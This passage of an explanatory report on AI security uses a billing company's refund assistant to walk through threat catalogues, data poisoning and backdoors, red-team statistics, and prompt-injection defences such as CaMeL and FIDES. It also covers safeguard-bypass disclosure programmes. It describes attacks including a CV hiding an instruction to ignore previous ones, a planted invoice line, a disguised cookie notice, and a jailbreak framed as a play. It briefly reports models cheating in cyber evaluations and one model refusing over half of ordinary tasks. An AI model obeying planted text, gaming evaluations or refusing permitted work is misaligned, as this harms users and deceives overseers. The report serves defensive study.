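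ATLAS also rates the maturity of its techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, which helps a small team decide what to address first. MITRE (2026) credits its Secure AI project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and more than 10 mitigations, as part of an effort to cover agents and language models better. These counts suggest that most of the new knowledge is about attacks, but they do not prove that defenders are losing, because one mitigation can address several techniques. In October 2025, the catalogue gained lateral movement, the tactic of going from one compromised part of a system to another. According to its entry, AI agents often have more permissions than standard user accounts. For example, the refund assistant can issue refunds, which the tenants who talk to it cannot do.

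*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy, classifies attacks mainly by what the attacker wants to violate. It lists five groups of attacks on generative AI: availability, integrity, privacy, misuse and supply-chain attacks. Its list for predictive AI, such as image classifiers, has no misuse group. Unlike STRIDE, the taxonomy has a category for misuse of generative AI, such as a tenant asking about poison.

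Prompt injection appears in four of the five groups, all but the supply chain, and its indirect form has separate entries under availability, integrity and privacy. This helps explain why the contractor's invoice was so hard to classify. STRIDE's classes mostly describe effects, while prompt injection is a method that can produce nearly all of them. A team would do better to draw prompt injection as a route on the diagram and then ask which effects an attacker could achieve through it.

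Vassilev and colleagues limit their work in two ways that matter to the billing company. They exclude failures that don't involve an adversary, such as inaccuracy, and they don't recommend how much risk an organisation should tolerate, because that depends on how the system is used.

The OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications is the shortest of the three catalogues. OWASP is a non-profit best known for its list of common security risks in web applications, and this list covers the risks in software built on a language model. The 2025 edition starts with prompt injection and includes "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. A developer could read the list in an afternoon and find a good reason to check the refund tool, but a list of ten is a poor basis for claiming that the company has considered everything. The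 UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* includes all three catalogues in its references. They work best together, with OWASP for the developers, ATLAS for the testers, and NIST's taxonomy for anyone who needs consistent terms.

### Poisoned data, stolen models and tampered components

Some attacks on the refund assistant begin well before a tenant types anything. On the diagram, data poisoning enters at the training data, here the two years of staff replies. An attacker who could insert examples there might train the model to approve refunds whenever a message contained a certain phrase. This kind of hidden trigger is known as a backdoor. The model could behave normally on every other message, so the company's usual tests would probably miss the backdoor.

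A poisoned reply in the training data and the contractor's planted line are both hostile text in a company file, but deleting them has different effects. Deleting the invoice keeps his line out of all future prompts. A model already trained on the poisoned reply stays the same after the reply is deleted, so the company has to go back to an earlier version or train again.

In 2019, Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because the field lacked standard ways to detect it and many developers trained on public data that nobody had checked. In one of their examples, a company trains a model on oil-price data from a trusted website. An attacker breaks into the website by conventional means and alters the figures, and the model's owner sees nothing wrong. They recommend including the training data and the systems that store it in the threat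 model, and recording where each item came from. Their ranking predates chatbots that search documents and use tools, and prompt injection is probably a more immediate concern for the billing company now. Poisoning remains a threat, however, and in October 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that such attacks may be easier than people had believed.

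The billing company can protect its own staff's replies, but it cannot inspect the data that the developer used to train the original model, so it has to rely on contracts, documents and the developer's reputation. That training data belongs on the developer's diagram, and the billing company's diagram shows only a line between the two firms.

There are two ways to steal a model. An intruder can copy the parameter file from the servers where the model runs, which is a conventional break-in to which conventional access controls apply. Someone can also send the model many permitted questions and train a copy on the answers. Marshall and colleagues include this second method because each query is legitimate on its own. Limiting the number of queries makes it slower and more expensive. The refund assistant's owner has less to lose from theft than the developer, since most of the model's value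 belongs to the developer. The bigger concern is that a thief with the file can remove the model's refusals through further training and run it without the developer's classifiers or account bans.

Tampered components can enter wherever the company installs a third-party component, such as a code library, a plug-in or the model file. STRIDE covers most of them under tampering, and hashes and scans work as they do for other software. Hashes and scans are less helpful if the supplier's model contained a backdoor from the start. A hash can confirm that the company received the file the supplier sent, but it can't detect a backdoor that was already in that file.

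### Penetration tests and red teams

Once the company has a threat model, it can commission tests. In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a system within an agreed scope and time, and report any ways in that they find. A clean report means that these testers, with the access and time they had, found no way in that remains open. This does not prove that the system is secure, but for conventional code it is decent evidence, because the code will keep behaving as it did during the test until somebody changes it.

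Much of the refund assistant suits this approach. To check the fifty-pound cap, a tester can bypass the model and send the refund tool a request for fifty-one pounds. If the tool rejects the request, and the tester confirms from the code that there is no other path to a payment, the cap will hold whatever the model outputs. The tester can use the same method to check that the look-up tool returns only one tenant's records. These results remain valid if the developer replaces the model but leaves the tools unchanged.

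The company needs a red team to test the model, but the team cannot try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible messages of 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many useful ones to test. Ordinary programs also accept an enormous range of inputs, but engineers can read the code to see which inputs it handles in the same way, then test one of each kind. Nobody can yet group a language model's inputs as reliably.

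Suppose the red team makes 3,000 attempts to obtain an improper refund and all of them fail. A standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the success rate, with 95% confidence, at about three divided by the number of attempts, or one in a thousand. That figure holds only if the attempts are independent and a random sample of what attackers will do. Attackers look for methods that work and then repeat them, so the limit applies only to the red team's methods. The AI Security Institute described a related problem in a November 2026 case study, which found that the choice of attack policy can produce misleading evaluations of monitors, the systems that watch a model for bad behaviour.

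A pass can also go out of date. The 2023 Guidelines recognise that a new model or an edited prompt calls for a fresh test, but a result can become outdated even if nothing in the system changes. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists newly discovered ways around safeguards among the outside developments that can change what users get from a model. The company could therefore reasonably ask for a report that gives the versions tested, the methods tried, how many attempts were made and how many worked, and repeat the tests when new attacks appear.

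### CREST's standard for testing firms

The billing company may not be able to judge whether an AI red-teaming firm is any good. To address this, CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security companies, launched its Security Testing of AI standard on 25 August 2026. According to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, staff competence, methods, governance, quality controls and tools, and the evidence for its conclusions. The firm must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time.

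The standard requires testing to cover the whole system, including prompts, retrieval, data sources, memory, tools and any downstream systems the AI's outputs affect. For the refund assistant, the test would extend from the contractor's upload page to the payment ledger. This scope is sound because the contractor's attack starts in a document and ends in a payment, and a test of the model alone could miss both.

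Readers could easily confuse this standard with another from CREST. A month earlier, Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, described new requirements for firms that use AI to run penetration tests on any kind of system. A firm could meet those requirements while knowing little about how to test a chatbot.

Accreditation shows that independent assessors found the testing firm competent and its methods adequate, which gives the billing company better grounds to trust the firm's report. It does not show that the systems the firm has tested are secure, and a competent firm may well report that the refund assistant has serious security flaws. Tarre notes that it is not yet clear whether the market will accept the accreditation as a useful filter.

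### Evaluating safeguards against misuse

A developer that wants to stop its model from helping with serious crimes has a harder problem than the billing company, because the damage happens elsewhere and no refund tool can cap it. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes a process for such developers. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand. It then lists its safeguards: those that block harmful behaviour, those that deny certain people access, and those that keep the other measures effective over time. It collects evidence from red teams, existing datasets and automated attacks, and outsiders gather or assess some of that evidence. It plans regular reassessment, then decides whether all of this justifies the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements. The paper does not cover security measures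 against model theft.

A developer that completes the process has explained its claim and given others something specific to criticise, which is considerably better than stating that the model "has safeguards". But the process does not settle how much evidence is enough, so two developers could follow it and set very different requirements. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the lack of an agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or how they compare across models.

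*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate risk from red-team results. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's example involves a hypothetical developer and a hypothetical attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

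Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer pays a red team to try to get the model to answer them despite the safeguards. The main result is a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they got answered against the time they spent evading safeguards. Testers keep their accounts even when the real system would have banned them, because repeated bans would disrupt the test. Instead, a separate team estimates how long it would take to get a new account, and the developer adds that to the tester's time.

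The developer then calculates the risk with this formula:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the "uplift", the risk that the assistant adds. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, which appears to be a misprint.)

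Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If an attacker makes *Q* requests per day, then *r* requests take *r/Q* days on an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the attacker needs an additional *E(r)* days to get the same answers, and so reaches the same chance of success later:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers and can make 10 requests a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days in total, and many attackers will have given up by then. How much the safeguards reduce risk depends on how many give up, which the developer can only estimate by asking experts.

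The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a chosen threshold. It then keeps testing, and commits to strengthening the safeguards or restricting access within a month of a warning that the risk will exceed the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold. They state that the one-month period is arbitrary and call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

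This approach partly answers the objection that the agencies' standards have no pass mark, because it connects a measured result to a decision. A developer with a good safety case has shown that the risk is below the threshold, provided that the experts' estimates are about right, the requests are representative, the red team is at least as capable as the attackers and the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Each condition needs its own evidence, and the last may be getting harder to support. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities. Cheating on a test of ability differs from refusing more often while under test, but it makes it harder to assume that a model behaves normally in an evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also describes a safety case as an ongoing process,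 which developers may have to revise as attackers and models change.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is difficult to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. The refund assistant faces such a threat, on a much smaller scale. The contractor needs only one improper approval, and he has his money before anyone could respond to a warning. Testing how long the model holds out would do little to help the company here. It could get a firmer answer from the refund tool. If the code allows each account one refund of at most £50 a month, 200 dishonest tenants can take no more than £10,000 a month, even if the model approves every request.

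## The view that a language model can always be confused, so the system around it must limit the damage

The cap in the refund tool works because it does not depend on the model. Some security specialists would design the whole system that way. They expect attackers to keep finding text that misleads language models, so they focus mainly on limiting what a misled model can do. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, states this view clearly in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published on 8 December 2025. He had noticed that many web security specialists saw prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection, an old flaw with a known fix, and he thinks the comparison is dangerous.

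### SQL injection and its cure

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose the billing company's staff look up statements by surname, and the programmers build each query by pasting whatever the user types between two quotation marks:

```
SELECT * FROM statements WHERE surname = 'Patel'
```

If someone types `x' OR '1'='1` in place of a surname, the database receives this:

```
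SELECT * FROM statements WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after the x ends the surname early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the query returns every tenant's statement.

A parameterised query has a placeholder where the surname would go:

```
SELECT * FROM statements WHERE surname = ?
```

The program sends the surname separately from the command. The database works out the structure of the command without it, so a quotation mark in the surname is another character to search for. The database looks for a tenant whose surname is `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. It treats anything else a user might type the same way, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the code.

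### Why a prompt has no placeholder

David C's example is a recruitment system. The software prompts a model to assess whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, and includes the candidate's CV in the prompt. One candidate has hidden an instruction in his CV for the model to ignore its previous ones and approve him for interview. A recruiter who opens the CV sees nothing odd, but the model receives the hidden text with the rest. If the model complies, the candidate's data has worked as an instruction, much as the stray quotation mark did in the database.

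Unlike a database, a language model gives the developer no placeholder for data. A database handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query keeps them apart. A model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. The developer can add a label saying that the CV is only data, but the label is more tokens, and the model may or may not act on it. David C also says that filters, and training a model to put its developer's instructions first, can make attacks fail more often but don't give the model a built-in distinction between instructions and data.

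He writes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. He is right to be cautious, because the lack of a built-in boundary does not prove that training could never produce a reliable one. But nobody can yet confirm such a boundary by inspecting a model, as an engineer can by inspecting a parameterised query. A company deciding this year whether to connect a model to its payment system should therefore plan for the model to fail.

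### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare prompt injection with another old problem, the confused deputy, which is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Suppose the billing company has a program that saves a copy of a tenant's statement under any file name the tenant chooses. The program has permission to write to every file on the server, but the tenant does not. If a tenant enters the name of the company's payment ledger, the program overwrites the ledger with his statement. He can do this without stealing a password or breaking into anything, because the program has permission to write to the ledger and doesn't check whether he does.

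An engineer can fix this program by making it save files with the tenant's permissions instead of its own, and the trick then fails every time. The contractor who plants a line in an invoice also gets a privileged program to act for him, but the engineer can't make the same fix inside the model, because the model can't reliably identify whose request it is acting on. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Its operator can make confusion less likely and less harmful but can't rule it out.

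### What the operator should do

David C ties his advice to the ETSI standard, so he is choosing among established methods rather than proposing a new discipline. He favours methods that still work after the model has failed.

The billing company's risk owner has to accept that some prompt injections may succeed, because no product can prevent them all. David C warns buyers about suppliers who claim to "stop" prompt injection and recommends suppliers who understand how their products reduce the risk.

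David C suggests estimating the possible damage by assuming that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. The billing company can imagine the contractor operating the refund tool himself. If refunds are capped at fifty pounds and allowed only when the accounts show two payments for the same job, he could not do much. If the tool also let him choose where the money goes, he could do a lot more, and the company should restrict the tool before improving the prompt. This is why David C prefers deterministic controls to attempts to keep hostile text away from the model.

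The operator should also log the model's tool calls and watch for failed ones. Attackers usually have to refine their wording, so a series of failures may reveal them before they succeed, unless they have practised on another model first.

David C says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Suppose a housing association wanted an assistant to read tenants' messages and issue eviction notices. No limit on the assistant would make a wrongful eviction tolerable, so the association should leave that decision to its staff. Businesses may find this the hardest advice to follow, and David C does not say how much risk is too much.

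David C fears that firms will repeat the history of SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s. By the time it peaked, around 2010, many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the problem. Defaults improved only after a decade of breaches. Firms are now building generative AI into most of their applications, and so far they have no defence equivalent to the parameterised query.

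### The privilege rule and an email assistant

The post also recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. This rule comes from an exchange on X between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the software developer who, according to TechSpot, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022.

Suppose an assistant can search its owner's mailbox, read her calendar, and send and delete messages, and she asks it to deal with an email from a stranger. The stranger has no right to search her mailbox, see her calendar or send messages in her name, so the assistant can't do these things either once his email is in the prompt. It can still summarise the email. If the conversation already contains private information, the summary should appear without links or images, because clicking a link or loading an image can send that information to an attacker.

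This rules out much of what people want from an email assistant. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, based on the user's recent messages. The assistant would need the sender's text and the private mailbox at the same time, which the rule forbids. It also could not accept a stranger's invitation or move a stranger's message to a folder after reading it. The user could still dictate a new message and have the assistant send it, as long as the prompt contained nothing from outsiders.

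The rule also depends on knowing who wrote each piece of text. A colleague's email may quote a stranger, and a long thread may include text from five people. The safe course is to allow only actions that all five are permitted to take, which leaves very little if one of them is an outsider.

Under the same rule, the refund assistant could not issue any refunds after reading a contractor's invoice, because contractors cannot issue refunds. But the billing company built it to check invoices and refund tenants. To keep both functions, the company would have to split the system so that one part reads the invoice and another part, which never sees it, decides what to do.

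### Designs that separate planning from reading

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model has tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model without tools. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed this idea into a fuller system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

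*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. In one example, a program finds Bob's email address in a team's chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting at 3pm.

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
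2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It reads the channel and stores the messages in a variable, without showing them to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model gets the messages and returns an email address in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy (a short function written by a person) checks the tags and allows or blocks the call.

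If an attacker posts a message in the channel telling the assistant to send him the user's files, the quarantined model may comply, but it has no tools, and the program has no step for sending files. The attacker could still get the quarantined model to return his address instead of Bob's. Separating the two models does not prevent this, so CaMeL also needs the tags. A policy can block messages to any address that came from an untrusted source or, as TechSpot notes, the system can ask the user to confirm.

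*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that is closer to a coded version of the privilege rule. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, and the system labels everything the model has seen for trustworthiness and confidentiality. If untrusted text enters the model's context, the trust label of the whole context drops, and a policy can then block consequential actions such as emailing an outsider. To avoid lowering the label, FIDES keeps untrusted results in variables and shows the model only what it needs. When data is combined, the restrictions of every source apply, so if Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

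Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, including the dual-model split and CaMeL's approach of writing a program first. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

In the strictest pattern, the action-selector, the model matches each request to an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. Willison points out that such an agent can't read an email or a web page. The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model read results, but only after it has committed to a set of actions. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the model first commits to reading the calendar and writing one email to the boss. A hostile calendar entry can then change the text of the email but not its recipient. Context minimisation is meant for cases where the user is the attacker.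 For example, a car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's message into a database search, then delete the message before writing a reply, so that instructions in the message can't make it offer a discount.

The map-reduce pattern would suit David C's recruiter. A separate model reads each CV and returns only set fields, such as years of experience, and ordinary code then ranks the candidates. A hidden line in one CV can't affect how the models read the others. It can still raise its author's score, which is all the candidate in the example wanted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because a candidate could do the same by sending a particularly good-looking CV. Accepting the risk is reasonable if a person will check the ranking, but not if the system hires people automatically.

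### What the guarantees cover

The main guarantee of CaMeL and similar designs is control-flow integrity, a term from older work on software security. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it for agents as keeping every tool call within a plan that depends only on trusted information. Because the interpreter enforces the plan, the guarantee holds however persuasive the planted text is. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a related result for a formal language that can describe such agents. If the program labels some data as untrusted, changing that data cannot affect any value that tests as trusted.

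An implementation can still fall short of its design. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss some indirect effects of untrusted data. Suppose a program sets a refund to fifty pounds, then reduces it to zero if the invoice shows no double charge. A contractor can prevent the reduction by falsifying the invoice to show one. The fifty pounds may keep its trusted label, even though his text determined that it would be paid. Engineers can fix this kind of bug in the ordinary way because the interpreter is conventional code.

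Untrusted data can also influence which branch of a plan the agent follows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a long program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as closing a cookie notice if there is one. The researchers disguised part of an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website without leaving its plan. Attacks still got through when they added two checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model. CaMeL's policies help little here, because the position of a click doesn't show what the click will do.

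The guarantee can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants' details. One agent fetched the details from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, much as a parameterised query keeps them separate for a database, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

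CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time while the program is running, so the system may discover a missing approval only at the last step. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, keeps these checks and adds another before any tool runs. It maps every route the program could take and searches for any that breaks a rule. For the billing company, one rule might be that every refund must follow a check of the accounts. If CaMeLoT finds a route that skips the account check, it gives the route to the planning model, which rewrites the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

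### Whether the designs disable the agents people want

When Willison proposed the dual-model design, he wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list with the action items from a colleague's latest email. CaMeL can do this with a program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the items, and adds them to the list. A line planted in the email could add a false item, but it could not delete his mailbox.

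Costa and colleagues give a harder example, in which the user asks the assistant to complete today's tasks from a to-do app. The planning model can't choose its tools until it has read the list. They distinguish the two kinds of request formally. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that would complete a task when the user's data is d. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

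⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

A plan written in advance can cover a data-independent task, such as sending a fixed message to a known address, but it can't cover everything that might come up in a data-dependent task, such as following every instruction on a list. Some of this lost functionality is given up deliberately, because if one assistant added items from emails to a list and another completed everything on it, a stranger could give orders by sending an email.

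Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness on a benchmark of 97 ordinary office, banking, Slack and travel tasks, each shared by several agents. They also ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent had CaMeL, and none succeeded against multi-CaMeL.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL on each agent | Tasks completed with multi-CaMeL |
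|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted nearly all of these attacks without the design, so their results show its drawbacks but very little about how much protection it adds. The models may still be unsafe without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested.

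The paper describes the performance loss as modest for the strongest models, which seems to understate it. With multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 lost about 20 percentage points on this benchmark, but only 8 on an industrial maintenance benchmark, where Claude Fable 5 lost about 20. Claude Fable 5's figures in the table are hard to interpret because it refused more than half of the ordinary tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test. On the tasks it did not refuse, it fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. Most failures in both CaMeL set-ups happened because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing the data.

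Performance fell further for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Foerster and colleagues took 109 tasks that an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. With their version of CaMeL, the agent completed 31 of them on the first attempt and 62 when success on any of five attempts counted. The second figure is the basis for their claim to retain up to 57% of performance. It is relevant to tasks such as formatting a document, where a user can keep the best of five results, but not to making a payment. The protected agent also used nearly twice as many tokens. These were 2025 models, and the quality of the planning model made the most difference, so newer models would probably do better.

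These comparisons are with an agent that has no such protection. The new designs are more useful than an agent that stops acting once it has read untrusted text. Costa and colleagues found that when FIDES and a basic agent both had to obey security policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With suitable policies, it also stopped every attack in the benchmark.

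For some jobs, the loss would be hard to accept. In the safest coding assistant design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, the assistant sees other people's code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, without explanations or examples. Many programmers would probably turn this protection off. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and recommend building agents for specific applications instead.

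All of these results come from researchers' benchmarks, not from products in daily use, so they can't show how much usefulness customers would give up for a guarantee. The billing company would probably give up little, because a refund for a duplicate payment follows the same few steps every time, and a programmer can write them down before anyone reads the invoice.

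## The view that safeguard bypasses should be reported and handled like software vulnerabilities

Limits on a model's tools don't prevent harm that needs no tools. A tenant who gets the rent assistant to explain how to make a poison has what he wanted as soon as the answer appears. Only the safeguards could have stopped him, and the people who maintain them can't respond to a bypass they don't know about. Software companies have the same problem with flaws in their products, and many rely on outsiders to report the ones their staff missed. On 2 September 2025, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed handling safeguard bypasses in a similar way.

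### The NCSC and AISI proposal

UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* makes this proposal in a blog post, written with the NCSC, about how far cyber security methods can reduce the risks of generative AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Kate S, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI, wrote the post. They started from the NCSC's disclosure toolkit for ordinary software. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they also drew on AISI's evaluations of safeguards and its experience judging the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest in attacking AI agents.

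Kate S and Kirk's advice covers two kinds of programme. A Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme takes reports of bypasses, and a Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme pays for them. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched bounties of this kind, and Kate S and Kirk thought these could reduce the threat from bypasses much as vulnerability disclosure makes ordinary software more secure.

The main benefit Kate S and Kirk expect from the programmes is that safeguards stay fit for purpose after a model's release. A red team usually has a few weeks to test a model, while users keep trying new ways to bypass its safeguards for as long as it is available. Kate S and Kirk also hope the programmes will encourage responsible disclosure and cooperation across the industry, involve more of the security community and give researchers practice. It would be hard to tell whether a particular programme had produced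 these further benefits.

They also set conditions for a programme, including a clearly defined scope so that participants know what counts as success. Defining the scope takes more work than it would for a web page, because someone has to decide in advance whether, for example, a vague or partly wrong answer about poisons counts as a bypass. The developer should first review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds, so that it doesn't pay outsiders to find problems its staff could easily have found. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing. Rowe explains that developers also need mature security and disclosure processes before they start, because otherwise they may mishandle the reports.

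Kate S and Kirk warn that triage could be a significant burden. Anyone who can type can attack a chatbot, so a popular one could attract many reports. Assessing some of them may require a specialist, such as a biologist to decide whether a chatbot's answer about a pathogen was accurate enough to matter, whereas an engineer with a browser can confirm a missing login check in a minute.

They add that a programme does not automatically make a model safer. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University, made a similar point in comments that Rowe published, saying that "disclosure on its own is not enough" if defences don't keep pace.

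Kate S and Kirk end the post with questions for further research. They ask what incentives participants need, how developers should mitigate reported weaknesses, and how to judge severity without knowing where someone will deploy the model. They also ask whether other areas of cyber security have useful tools, how companies could cooperate on attacks that work against several models, and how public the programmes should be. The proposal is fairly definite about the reporting and validation stages of the conventional cycle, but leaves most of remediation and publication open.

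### One report, from submission to mitigation

Suppose a tenant who works in computer security asks the rent assistant how to make a poison, presenting the request as a scene from a play, and the assistant explains. She wants to report the bypass, and she starts the same way she would if she were reporting the missing login check.

She first has to decide where to send her report. The billing company runs the assistant, but another firm made the model. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know what channels existed or which one suited a particular flaw.

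Next she has to describe the system she attacked. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter reached it (for example, through a website or inside another company's product) and where the reporter was, since local laws vary. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. The tenant may not even know the name, because the portal calls it "your rent assistant". The billing company could find the details in its logs, if it keeps good ones, so a report sent straight to the developer may lack information that only the operator has.

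The evidence is harder to handle in this case. The first tenant needed only her own statement to prove that the statement page was open, but the proof here is a set of instructions for making a poison. If the reporter includes them, copies will end up in email accounts and ticketing systems at two companies. Removing the dangerous parts would leave whoever assesses the report unable to tell whether the instructions would have worked. With images of child sexual abuse, a reporter may not have this choice, because possessing or submitting them may be illegal even as evidence, as Longpre and colleagues point out. Few of the systems they surveyed give any guidance about it.

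The engineer who receives the report then tries to reproduce the jailbreak. The assistant's answers vary, so it may refuse a prompt that worked for the tenant. If the jailbreak works on one attempt in five, an engineer who tries it five times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing only refusals. A useful report therefore includes how many attempts the tenant made and how many succeeded, and the engineer has to make enough attempts to detect a success rate of that size.

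Even a long run of refusals may not mean that the tenant was wrong, because the developer might have changed the model or its classifiers since she wrote. With conventional software, the engineer would install the old version and check. A billing company that rents its model can do this only if the developer keeps the old version available, along with the safeguards in use at the time.

Then the engineer has to decide whether the report is new. Under the CVE rules, two flaws are separate if they need separate repairs, and an engineer can usually tell by reading the code. Suppose another tenant gets the same poison instructions by asking for a bedtime story. Nobody can tell by reading the model's parameters whether the play and the story work for the same reason. The developer could train a classifier to catch one and see whether it also stops the other, but by then it has already done the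 repair. This matters most where a bounty pays only for new jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques, though it is hard to say how many separate flaws those jailbreaks represent.

The repair is easier to deliver than most software updates. The housing associations had to install the new version of the billing program themselves, and some would have taken months. A developer that hosts its own model can protect every customer at once by putting a new classifier in front of it, though it can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

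### The report that took Fable 5 offline

A report from June 2026 shows how much can depend on these judgements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon bypassed some of them and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and on 12 June imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

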